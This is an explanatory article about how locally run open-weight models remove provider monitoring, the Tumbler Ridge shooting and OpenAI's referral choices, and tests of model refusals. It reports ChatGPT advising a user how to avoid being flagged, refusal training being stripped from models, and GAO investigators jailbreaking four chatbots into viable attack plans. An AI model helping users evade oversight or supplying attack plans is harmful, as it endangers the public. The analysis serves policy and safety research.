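# Locally run open-weight AI models and the loss of provider visibility into attackers

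## What a provider sees, and what running a model offline removes

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has published as a file anyone can download. Most people instead use AI through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the model runs on a company's servers and the company can refuse a request, record it and tell the police. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, no such company is involved. In 2026 several writers on terrorism and biosecurity argued that this removes one of the few chances to notice someone planning a mass-casualty attack alone. How much it removes depends partly on how these models run and who else is involved in running them.

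### Weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. A comparatively small program uses them to turn a user's text into an answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and a computer with enough memory can run the model.

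Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API that the developer controls. Open-weight models can be downloaded from a public website. Journalists often call them "open source", which is slightly inaccurate because most of their developers don't release the training data and code, but the weights are what matter for oversight.

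A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month, because removing the model from a website does not delete the copies already on people's disks.

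### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a man wants a chatbot's help planning an attack on a crowd. He first needs an account, which links his messages to one another and to whatever he told the company when he signed up.

The next obstacle is the model's own training. As OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains, the company trains its models to refuse requests for "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence", while still answering historical or factual questions about violence. (How reliably models refuse is another matter, and it varies a good deal from one to the next.)

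Separate programs scan what a user writes and what the model returns. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists misuse classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. Some of these checks work on single messages, but OpenAI also looks for patterns within a long conversation or across several, because a message may look harmless alone but not as part of the series. Finding those patterns requires a stored record of the earlier messages.

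Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems have flagged it as a violation, and keeps the classification scores for up to seven years.

When an exchange is flagged at OpenAI, trained reviewers read it with the surrounding conversation, then dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it up for closer study. If they find a serious enough breach, the company closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so it can't be used to estimate how many would-be attackers the company encountered.

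The last step is referral. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Its staff can refer someone who has never specified a target, a means and a date. How often providers make such referrals is contested.

Police can also request logs from the company. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A detective who already has a suspect can therefore request conversations that no classifier flagged, if the company still has them.

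### The same request at home

Now the man runs a model on his own computer, with no account and no internet connection. The model still refuses, at least at first, because the developer's training is part of the file he downloaded. But people who have a model's published weights can remove its refusal training.

Someone who runs a model offline has no misuse classifier unless he installs one. Developers can publish filters alongside their weights, and Casper and colleagues think these are valuable, but a user who controls the machine can leave them off. There is also no provider log. If his software keeps a history, it is stored on his own disk, where investigators might find it after seizing the computer, but it alerts nobody before then. Human review, account closure and referral also disappear, because there is no company to carry them out.

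Refusing a harmful request and detecting the person who made it are separate protections, though the literature tends to conflate them. For detection, where the model runs matters more than whether it refuses. A hosted service may flag a user because of repeated refused requests, but a locally run model alerts no one, even if it refuses every time. An unrestricted model running on a company's server may answer everything and still leave a record that police can obtain.

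### Open-weight does not mean offline

Many people use open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, without downloading them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Z.ai can monitor the copy it serves to its own customers and put protections around it, but those protections don't come with the downloaded weights, and someone can run the same model where no company monitors its use.

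There are roughly four ways to run a model. The first works for both closed and open-weight models, but an ordinary user can use the others only if the weights are published.

| Where the model runs | Who can see requests and answers | What else an outsider can see | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer sees the account and its history | The developer |
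| A hosting company's service | The hosting company, but not the model's developer | The hosting company sees the account and payment | The hosting company |
| A rented cloud machine | Normally only the user | The cloud company sees the customer, the payment and how much computing the customer uses | The cloud company |
| The user's own machine | Only the user | The download site may have a record that someone fetched the file | Nobody |

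The argument most often omits the hosting company, which is in the same position as OpenAI or Anthropic and could run the same checks. Whether it does depends on the company and the law where it operates. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, worries that somebody will offer a powerful model, stripped of its refusals, as a service from a permissive jurisdiction. That provider would see all use of the model but report none of it. Hadley proposes extending duties along the supply chain to model repositories, infrastructure firms and hosting companies. The hosting companies would check on customers who run unrestricted versions at scale.

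A cloud company knows who its customer is but does not ordinarily inspect what happens inside the rented machine. Researchers are working on hardware that could verify which computations run on a chip, and for whom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such verification as a possible safeguard but notes that it cannot catch every kind of threat and that some versions need special equipment.

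A download record does little to single out an attacker when a popular model is downloaded millions of times a month, presumably mostly for ordinary reasons such as keeping confidential data in-house.

### The argument and its premises

Adam Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works on terrorist use of the internet. He writes in *CTC Sentinel*, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that a stripped model on private hardware means "no account, no logging, no content filtering". No company sets rules for the user or can cut him off. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, similarly describes "no API, no logging, no telemetry" (telemetry is the usage data that software sends back to its maker). Kim allows for possible exceptions where a company hosts the model.

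The factual core is not in much dispute, even among developers. Staff of Z.ai helped to write the framework in which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list "loss of visibility for developers" among the risks of misuse. What people can reasonably dispute is how far that loss helps an attacker, and the full argument needs five premises:

1. People can remove a model's refusals.
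2. Nobody can report what nobody sees.
3. Models that run on a private machine are capable enough to matter.
4. Attackers will choose them.
5. The remaining chance of detection lies in the physical world.

There is strong evidence that refusals can be removed from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough effort can undo the safeguards of any such model, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can alter a model and share it with many others, so not every user has to do that work. A published model that kept its refusals despite determined and skilled attempts to remove them would be evidence against the premise, but Hadley knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test. He also notes that altered models often perform worse than the originals, so an attacker may end up with a more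 compliant but less capable model. Removing refusals also doesn't add knowledge, so a model has less dangerous information to give if its developer kept such material out of the training data.

Almost by definition, providers cannot report misuse they cannot see, so the harm from losing that visibility depends on how useful their reports were. The loss is serious if referrals have stopped attacks. If providers mostly miss such users, or see them and do not report them, the loss is smaller than the argument implies. Tse and colleagues propose some substitutes, such as monitoring abuse of comparable closed models to infer what users of open ones are probably doing. This might reveal a type of misuse, but it will not identify individual users.

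Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the models and skills compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that figure includes models too large to run on a home computer. For a person working alone and offline, the more relevant estimate is that models that fit on one gaming graphics card match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to the tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, and the institute cautions against applying that figure to other capabilities.

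A lag in months does not show whether a model is useful to an attacker. In 2025 several developers put stronger safeguards on new closed models because the models had triggered early warning tests, or because the developers could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for dangerous capability. If the lag for home machines is the same on dangerous tasks as on general benchmarks, home machines should be able to run models of about that ability around now, but that is a big assumption. Benchmarks compare models with each other and don't measure uplift, which is what a model adds to a person's ability beyond what ordinary sources offer. Measuring uplift takes trials with people. If novices with a model did no better in those trials than novices with a search engine, that would weaken the premise that these models help attackers, however short the lag.

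The claim that attackers will choose local models is the weakest of the five. Hadley builds it on the work of three sceptics, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who had argued in the same journal that generative AI offers terrorists efficiency rather than transformation, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts nearly all of this and replies that a stripped model on private hardware fits the description. It may, but a free chatbot on a phone fits better in every respect except secrecy, so the claim depends on attackers valuing secrecy enough to take the extra trouble. Some evidently do not. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites reporting by *The New York Times* that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with mostly closed AI.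 Tse and colleagues add that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes serious computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced groups.

If investigators repeatedly found local models on seized computers, that would support the premise. Many cases of attackers using ordinary chatbots would count against it, but less than one might think, because provider logs are one way investigators learn that an attacker used AI at all. Offline use is harder to discover, so any list of known cases will under-represent it. Hadley makes the related point that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years before.

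Someone planning a biological or chemical attack with an offline model still has to obtain materials and equipment, and a seller may notice. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that publishing the weights of sufficiently capable models would cause many deaths while biodefence is as weak as it is now. It adds that much better synthesis screening, the checks DNA suppliers make on orders and customers, could reduce the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes screening among the measures that build resilience, but notes little concrete evidence that such measures work in an AI context.

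Cases in which a purchase gave the only warning would support the premise that, without a provider, only purchases can reveal an attacker. Attacks with a car or a kitchen knife, which require no unusual purchase, are a problem for it. So are plots that came to light because someone who was neither a provider nor a seller spoke up, such as a relative, an informant or an online acquaintance.

Authorities can also take a long time to act on physical evidence. Kim's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) describes a January 2026 raid in which Las Vegas police and the FBI found refrigerators, freezers, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquids in a suburban house. The house was connected to an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where thousands of vials had been found three years earlier. The authorities had known of possible Las Vegas links since 2023, but they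 raided the house only after a separate tip.

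## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reporting by providers

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then shot and killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

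In June 2025 OpenAI reviewed the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and closed her account, but did not tell the police. The attack still happened, even though OpenAI had the visibility it would have lost if she had used a locally run model. The details suggest that provider visibility is quite useful and that OpenAI wasted it, rather than that it has little use, but the case for this is weaker than the lawsuits against the company imply.

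### What OpenAI saw and decided

The fullest official account is a letter from O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the user's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not refer her to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for referral at the time.

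Accounts differ on how close OpenAI came to alerting the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and that management decided against it. The province of British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province announced the lawsuit in July 2026 and had filed it in California by 21 September. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI has asked for the dismissal of dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that they belong in a Canadian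 court.

Besides imminence, OpenAI cited a concern that "over-enforcement" could hurt young people, for instance if police turned up unannounced at their door. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, quotes this rationale in its work on regulating chatbots.

After the ban, she returned to ChatGPT with a second account that OpenAI's checks for returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, later reviewed large parts of both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that he found long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, discussions of firearms and explosives, and uploaded images of deadly violence. ChatGPT refused some of her requests and answered others, and it gave her advice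 on how to avoid being flagged again. She was still using it on the day of the attack.

Follman could not find out whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, and OpenAI declined to say. If they did, someone had a second chance to act. If they did not, OpenAI was in practice hardly watching this user during the months that mattered most, and an offline model would have given her little extra secrecy.

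### Whether a report would have helped

Police already had reasons to worry about the shooter, though the province may be right to argue in its court filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, notes that officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized firearms from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned to get them back. OpenAI knew only what she typed, which was less than the people closest to the case knew.

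A report in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, might have led only to one more visit to a house that officers already knew. But the police knew the shooter's history and had not seen the conversations, while OpenAI had only the conversations. A description of a shooting is more worrying when its author has been in hospital and there have been guns in the house. OpenAI's reviewers could not have known that, yet they were left to judge alone whether a threat was credible, which was the hardest part of the job. That is a reason to refer more cases to someone who can check.

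### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers met senior OpenAI staff on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Evan Solomon, on the government's disappointment that the company had brought "no substantial new safety measures". In O'Leary's letter two days later, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems should be. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised for the failure to notify the police.

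The more important change was to the threshold for reporting. In June 2025 reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning". The rule OpenAI published in April 2026 requires an imminent and credible risk, whether or not the user has described a plan. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, still involves only the company and the user.

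O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The attack was still eight months away at that point, which suggests that the company now reads "imminent" loosely. She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", which seems to place at least part of the change before the shooting. If so, an obvious next step was to review the accounts OpenAI had banned for violence under the old rule, but she didn't mention such a review in her letter.

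### What the law requires

Canada and the United States both require online providers to report child sexual abuse material, but it is much less clear whether providers must report planned violence. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing law required OpenAI to report to anyone, and AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), a weak source, finds no clear legal obligation on chatbot companies. The European Union comes closest to requiring such reports, because its Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The drafters had in mind services that store what users post, and it is less obvious that the rule covers conversations with a chatbot.

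The Canadian government introduced its proposed response, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), in June. Under the bill, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when a company *should* notify the RCMP that a user may kill or seriously injure someone, but reporting to the police is not among the duties the bill lists for chatbot operators. Companies would have to disclose their criteria for notifying the RCMP, "if any", and how many times they had done so. When a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content.

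British Columbia welcomed the bill but wanted more (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September the province's attorney general also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). A stricter law might not have changed much in this case. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal baseline would probably "not … differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. The bill is not yet law. A Commons committee was close to finishing its hearings in early December 2026 and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) by the media-policy blogger howardalaw.

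The bill would not cover a model running on someone's own computer, because it defines a chatbot service as a system that "communicates over the Internet" and that the public can reach through a website or an application. It would also apply automatically only to services with many users, so a small hosting company would not be covered unless the government designated it.

### How often providers refer users

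There is no good public figure for referrals over violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 doesn't give one, though it does list 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that OpenAI sent to the American clearinghouse for such reports. That total shows that a provider can report on a large scale when it has to. But it is a poor guide to reporting on violence, because an image of child sexual abuse is illegal whatever the user intends, while a paragraph about a shooting may be a story, an expression of fear or a plan.

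The same page reports that in the first half of 2026 governments sent OpenAI 620 requests for account details and similar data, 146 for the content of conversations, and 28 emergency requests. These were up from 224, 75 and 10 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146, 62 and one of the 2025 requests respectively.

The government makes these requests when it already has somebody or something to investigate, whereas a referral starts with the provider. The totals cover every kind of crime, so they show little about terrorism or mass shootings, but they do show that investigators are seeking chatbot records increasingly often.

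### Warning and reconstruction

The Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas is an example of this second use. On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Six days later, the Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. As far as is publicly known, the company did not alert the police beforehand.

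His questions helped investigators work out how he had prepared, but they could not help the people standing near the hotel. People discussing provider logs often conflate warning of an attack with reconstructing it afterward, which have different requirements. A warning requires software to flag a conversation before the plan is carried out, a reviewer to take it seriously, and the police to act. Reconstruction requires only a surviving record and an investigator who can get it.

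In the Tumbler Ridge case, the first account was a possible warning, and the second became evidence that OpenAI gave to the police after the shooting. But it refused the British Columbia government's request for the chat history, according to Weichel.

When an attacker runs a model offline, no provider can see the conversations and warn police. Reconstructing events after the attack is less affected, as long as the conversations are still on his computer. But police need to know whose computer to seize, and if the attacker's copy is gone, no company has another.

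### Arrests that followed a referral

Two cases from August 2026 show that a provider's warning can lead to an arrest. In Florida, a man described to ChatGPT a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend, and police arrested him after OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, a man was arrested after he discussed harming himself and his eight-year-old son and OpenAI alerted the authorities, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026). Both entries come from an incident database whose summaries are AI-generated from news reports, so some details may be wrong.

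Neither man was planning a mass-casualty attack, and an arrest does not prove that either would have carried out his plan. Still, both had typed their plans into an ordinary commercial chatbot, and the reporting process worked from the automated flag through to the police.

In a third August case, police in Montreal arrested a minor who had allegedly used AI to plan an attack on a school. The OECD's *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026) attributes the arrest to a tip from the FBI but does not explain where the FBI got it. An AI company may have supplied it, but the suspect had also posted threats on Telegram, where anyone might have seen them.

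Publicly known examples of a referral stopping a mass-casualty plot are therefore rare, and none of these three clearly qualifies. The real number could well be higher. Police have good reasons not to reveal how a tip began, and courts often keep cases against minors private. Some referrals will lead to a conversation or hospitalization, with no arrest for journalists to report. Bill C-34 would also keep some of this information hidden by barring companies from publishing the circumstances of a notification.

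The hidden number may not be very large. OpenAI faces dozens of claims over a referral it did not make, so it would benefit from showing that its referrals save lives. Prosecutors might object if it described a case, but it could publish a total without identifying anyone. Some of its employees also seem to doubt that the number is large. AI Law Wiki cites a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI staff raised alarms about failures to report violent users.

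### Missed attackers and false reports

If a provider reported everyone who talks about violence, most of the people it reported would not be attackers. Attackers are so rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT that even a very accurate system would mostly flag people who are not attackers.

Suppose a service has 500 million users, and in a given year 100 of them discuss an attack they intend to carry out. Its software flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. This produces about 50,000 false flags, or more than 550 for each attacker flagged. Human reviewers then decide which cases to send to the police. Under a looser rule, they refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 1% of the wrongly flagged users; under a stricter rule, they refer 40% and 0.1%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies knows the true figures.

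| Illustrative result for one year | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred to the police | 72 | 36 |
| Attackers missed | 28 | 64 |
| Other users referred to the police | 500 | 50 |
| Share of referrals that concern an attacker | About 1 in 8 | About 2 in 5 |

Moving from the stricter rule to the looser one catches 36 more attackers, but it also refers 450 more people to the police who were not planning anything, or 12 to 13 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that trade-off to stop a school shooting. But the result depends heavily on the assumed number of attackers. If there were ten instead of 100, only about one in 70 referrals under the looser rule would concern an attacker.

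A false report does less harm if it leads to a phone call from a trained officer who has checked the file than if it sends armed police to a teenager's bedroom door. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also objects that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that it would rely entirely on a last resort.

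Some responses do less harm when they are mistaken. OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, if they have linked their accounts. In April it announced a similar feature for adults, who can name a trusted contact. Parents and friends may also know things that a reviewer does not. But notifying someone would be a bad idea if that person were the intended victim, and in Tumbler Ridge the shooter's mother was among the dead.

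More reporting could also drive some users to models that nobody monitors. A careful attacker who reads that chatbot companies report users to the police has a reason to switch to a locally run model, while a novelist or an anxious teenager is more likely to stay and be flagged. Yet the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened another ChatGPT account even though she knew from her ban that OpenAI was monitoring users.

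## The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark and the value of refusals

ChatGPT refused some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests and answered others. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) presents an attempt to measure how often AI models fail to refuse requests for help with terrorism. The organisation, which Adam Hadley directs, published the pilot results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026.

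Refusals matter to the argument about offline models because they affect how much an attacker gains by running an unrestricted version at home. He gains a lot if hosted models refuse nearly everything, but mainly privacy if they already answer most of his questions.

### How the pilot worked

The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. They ranged from small models that run on modest hardware to the flagships of large developers. Two of the open-weight models were unrestricted versions that third parties had made and put online, which the testers included as a worst case.

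Tech Against Terrorism lists 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the benchmark's pilot tested 26 of them. Every test was a single question in English. If a model refused, the testers did not argue or ask again. They graded nearly 2,500 answers. If these were divided evenly, each model gave about 90, or three or four for each type of misuse.

The testers also varied whether a request came with a stated wish to cause harm, no stated purpose, or a claim to be doing research.

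To judge uplift, the testers graded how much further each model's answer went than what a competent person could find from public sources in a comparable time. Software ran the equivalent web searches to gather that public material. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the testers also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer doesn't help.

This is a better baseline than asking whether the information exists online. A lot of dangerous information does, and much of the work is finding it, telling good sources from bad and fitting the pieces together. But the method only compares two texts, and nobody tried to use either one. "Uplift" in this benchmark is therefore a grader's judgement that an answer would help. It also depends on how long the searcher is assumed to keep looking, because someone willing to read for a month could presumably learn much of what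 the model adds.

### What the models answered

About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what the search found. The models fully refused in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. A careless grader could easily count these answers as refusals.

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research and the technical content stayed the same. Some of that rise is intentional, because developers want their models to help people who study terrorism. But a model can't check who is asking. A company that runs the model can at least look at the account's history or ask for credentials.

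The 17% is harder to excuse, since in those cases the user had announced a harmful purpose.

Refusals also varied by topic, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Hadley suspects that developers trained their models on the dangerous questions they expected people to ask. That seems plausible, and it means a high refusal rate on the best-known topics can give a misleading picture of the rest.

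Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed was not what separated safer models from less safe ones. That may be right about trained refusals, but the two unrestricted versions complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Most of the models behind the 57% average were open-weight, every model seems to count about equally however many people use it, and two were the unrestricted versions. The average therefore shouldn't be read as the refusal rate of services like ChatGPT. Without the two unrestricted versions, it would be roughly 61%. The press release gives no separate average for the four closed models, and four would be too few to say much about closed models in general.

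A real attacker would keep trying after a refusal, so Hadley treats all the figures as lower bounds. But the figures could be higher than what most users encounter if the most popular services refuse more than the average model in the sample. They could also be too high if the graders were generous about what counts as help.

### Being willing to help and being able to

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, not how well it can answer. A weak model that never refuses may get important parts of its answers wrong, while a very capable one may refuse questions it could answer correctly. In Hadley's account, capability limits how much a model could help an attacker, and its refusals determine how much of that help it gives.

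In the pilot, about 43% of answers were not full refusals, but only about a third of all answers gave usable help. So roughly a quarter of the answers that were not full refusals were no more useful than a web search.

The results for the unrestricted versions need the same caution. Compliance of 89% or 100% shows that refusals were almost entirely gone, but not how good the answers were. Measuring the quality of the answers requires capability tests, such as those OpenAI ran in biology on its open-weight model gpt-oss.

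In the pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the search found. Nine gave material that the testers considered both accurate and usable. At most two of the nine were unrestricted versions, so at least seven models with their refusal training intact did this in response to single questions. One such answer is a low threshold and does not amount to a working weapon, but these were supposed to be the questions that models handle best.

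Hadley also thinks it is a mistake to look only for a single disclosure that makes a harmless person dangerous. A model that withholds every technical detail may still talk someone out of his hesitation, correct a mistake in his plan, or treat the plan as serious, and these effects accumulate over a long conversation. This is a fair point, and the history of the Tumbler Ridge accounts makes it hard to dismiss. But the pilot can't support it, because single questions don't allow a relationship to develop.

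### The October results

By October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five models had failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

That is a strict standard. A model with a 1% chance of fully answering each of 200 questions about mass-casualty attacks would fail about 87% of the time. The strictness is reasonable because someone planning an attack can ask as often as he likes and keep whatever he gets. But a failure rate of three in five does not show that three in five models readily help terrorists.

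Every unrestricted version also failed, but so many ordinary models failed that this alone shows little about the effect of removing refusals. A before-and-after comparison is more informative. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) describes a small Meta model that scored 97 out of 100 as published, a comfortable pass on score, and about three once its refusals had been removed. Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful use, but such policies have little effect on someone running the model at home.

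Tech Against Terrorism also counted more than 29,000 repositories on a popular model-sharing site that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. Many of these are probably copies or variants of one another, and the count doesn't show who downloads them or why. The organisation found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it had tested, except for one extremist chatbot. It separately counts more than 30 real incidents in which AI assisted an attack or plot. There is therefore good evidence of the supply of unrestricted models but little of terrorist demand for them.

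Tech Against Terrorism wants limits on the distribution of modified models, independent safety tests, and better protection against the removal of refusals. The model-sharing site said it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, but warned that some of the recommendations could harm open research. Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in the matter because it runs a benchmark of the kind it recommends, though that is no reason to doubt its numbers.

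### Four chatbots and the Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a test closer to what a determined attacker would do. For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), GAO investigators spent part of the spring trying to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, they posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the test.

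The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused or otherwise resisted at some point, but the investigators got past their safeguards with commonly known techniques. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable.

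None of the information was new, but GAO was concerned that the chatbots had put it together within hours, when it might otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO's summary describes no second team that tried the same task with only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. GAO adds that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators may well be better at this than most attackers.

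The test can't show which chatbot is safest. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform produced which result. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. All four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the spring, but confirming this would require repeating the test.

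GAO lists denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts among the companies' responses, though its summary does not make clear which company did what. At least one company therefore seems to have decided that a user had gone too far, but the investigators still got a plan. An automated system can suspend an account without anyone reading the conversation, so a suspension does not mean that anyone at the company understood what the user was planning.

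GAO's summary mentions no referral to the police. A company could have made one without GAO hearing about it, but a referral would have been the best defence when the companies replied to the findings. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes replies that mostly pointed to existing policies and to the limits of what the technology can prevent. It looks as if four apparent terrorists got their plans and nobody called the police, although the public evidence doesn't prove it.

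Representatives of one company discussed more than 300 of GAO's test prompts with the agency. They said that a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. By the company's count, none of the answers was harmful, yet GAO obtained the information it wanted. Either the company misjudged some of the answers, or answers that looked harmless individually formed a plan when combined.

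If the second explanation is right, better refusals would not have been enough, because refusal training mostly deals with one request at a time. The provider would have had to look at the whole series of requests. In this case the series was conspicuous, since the model refused about a hundred of the 300. A person reviewing the account could hardly have missed that, but the provider would first have needed to ask someone to review it.

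### Dangerous biology questions

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how 52 models from ten developers respond to biology questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 questions and checked them over three rounds. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous information, which SecureBio thinks a model should withhold from everyone. Another 149 concern research that could be misused and that a model should discuss only with verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless questions that a model should answer, though some come close to sensitive topics.

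The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398 questions that SecureBio thinks should not be answered for a member of the public, and the least cautious refused under 10%. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half.

The caution of the best closed models made them refuse some harmless questions, but not many. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless questions, and even the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. Most of the mistaken refusals were on questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. An open-weight developer could therefore raise its model's refusal rate considerably without making the model useless to biology students, although anyone with the weights could then undo the change.

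BioTIER measures whether models refuse. SecureBio has not yet added grades for the quality of the answers models give when they don't refuse, or tested how well refusals hold up against people who try to get around them. The GAO test is a reason to be careful about assuming that a model that refuses almost every direct question would also refuse a persistent user.

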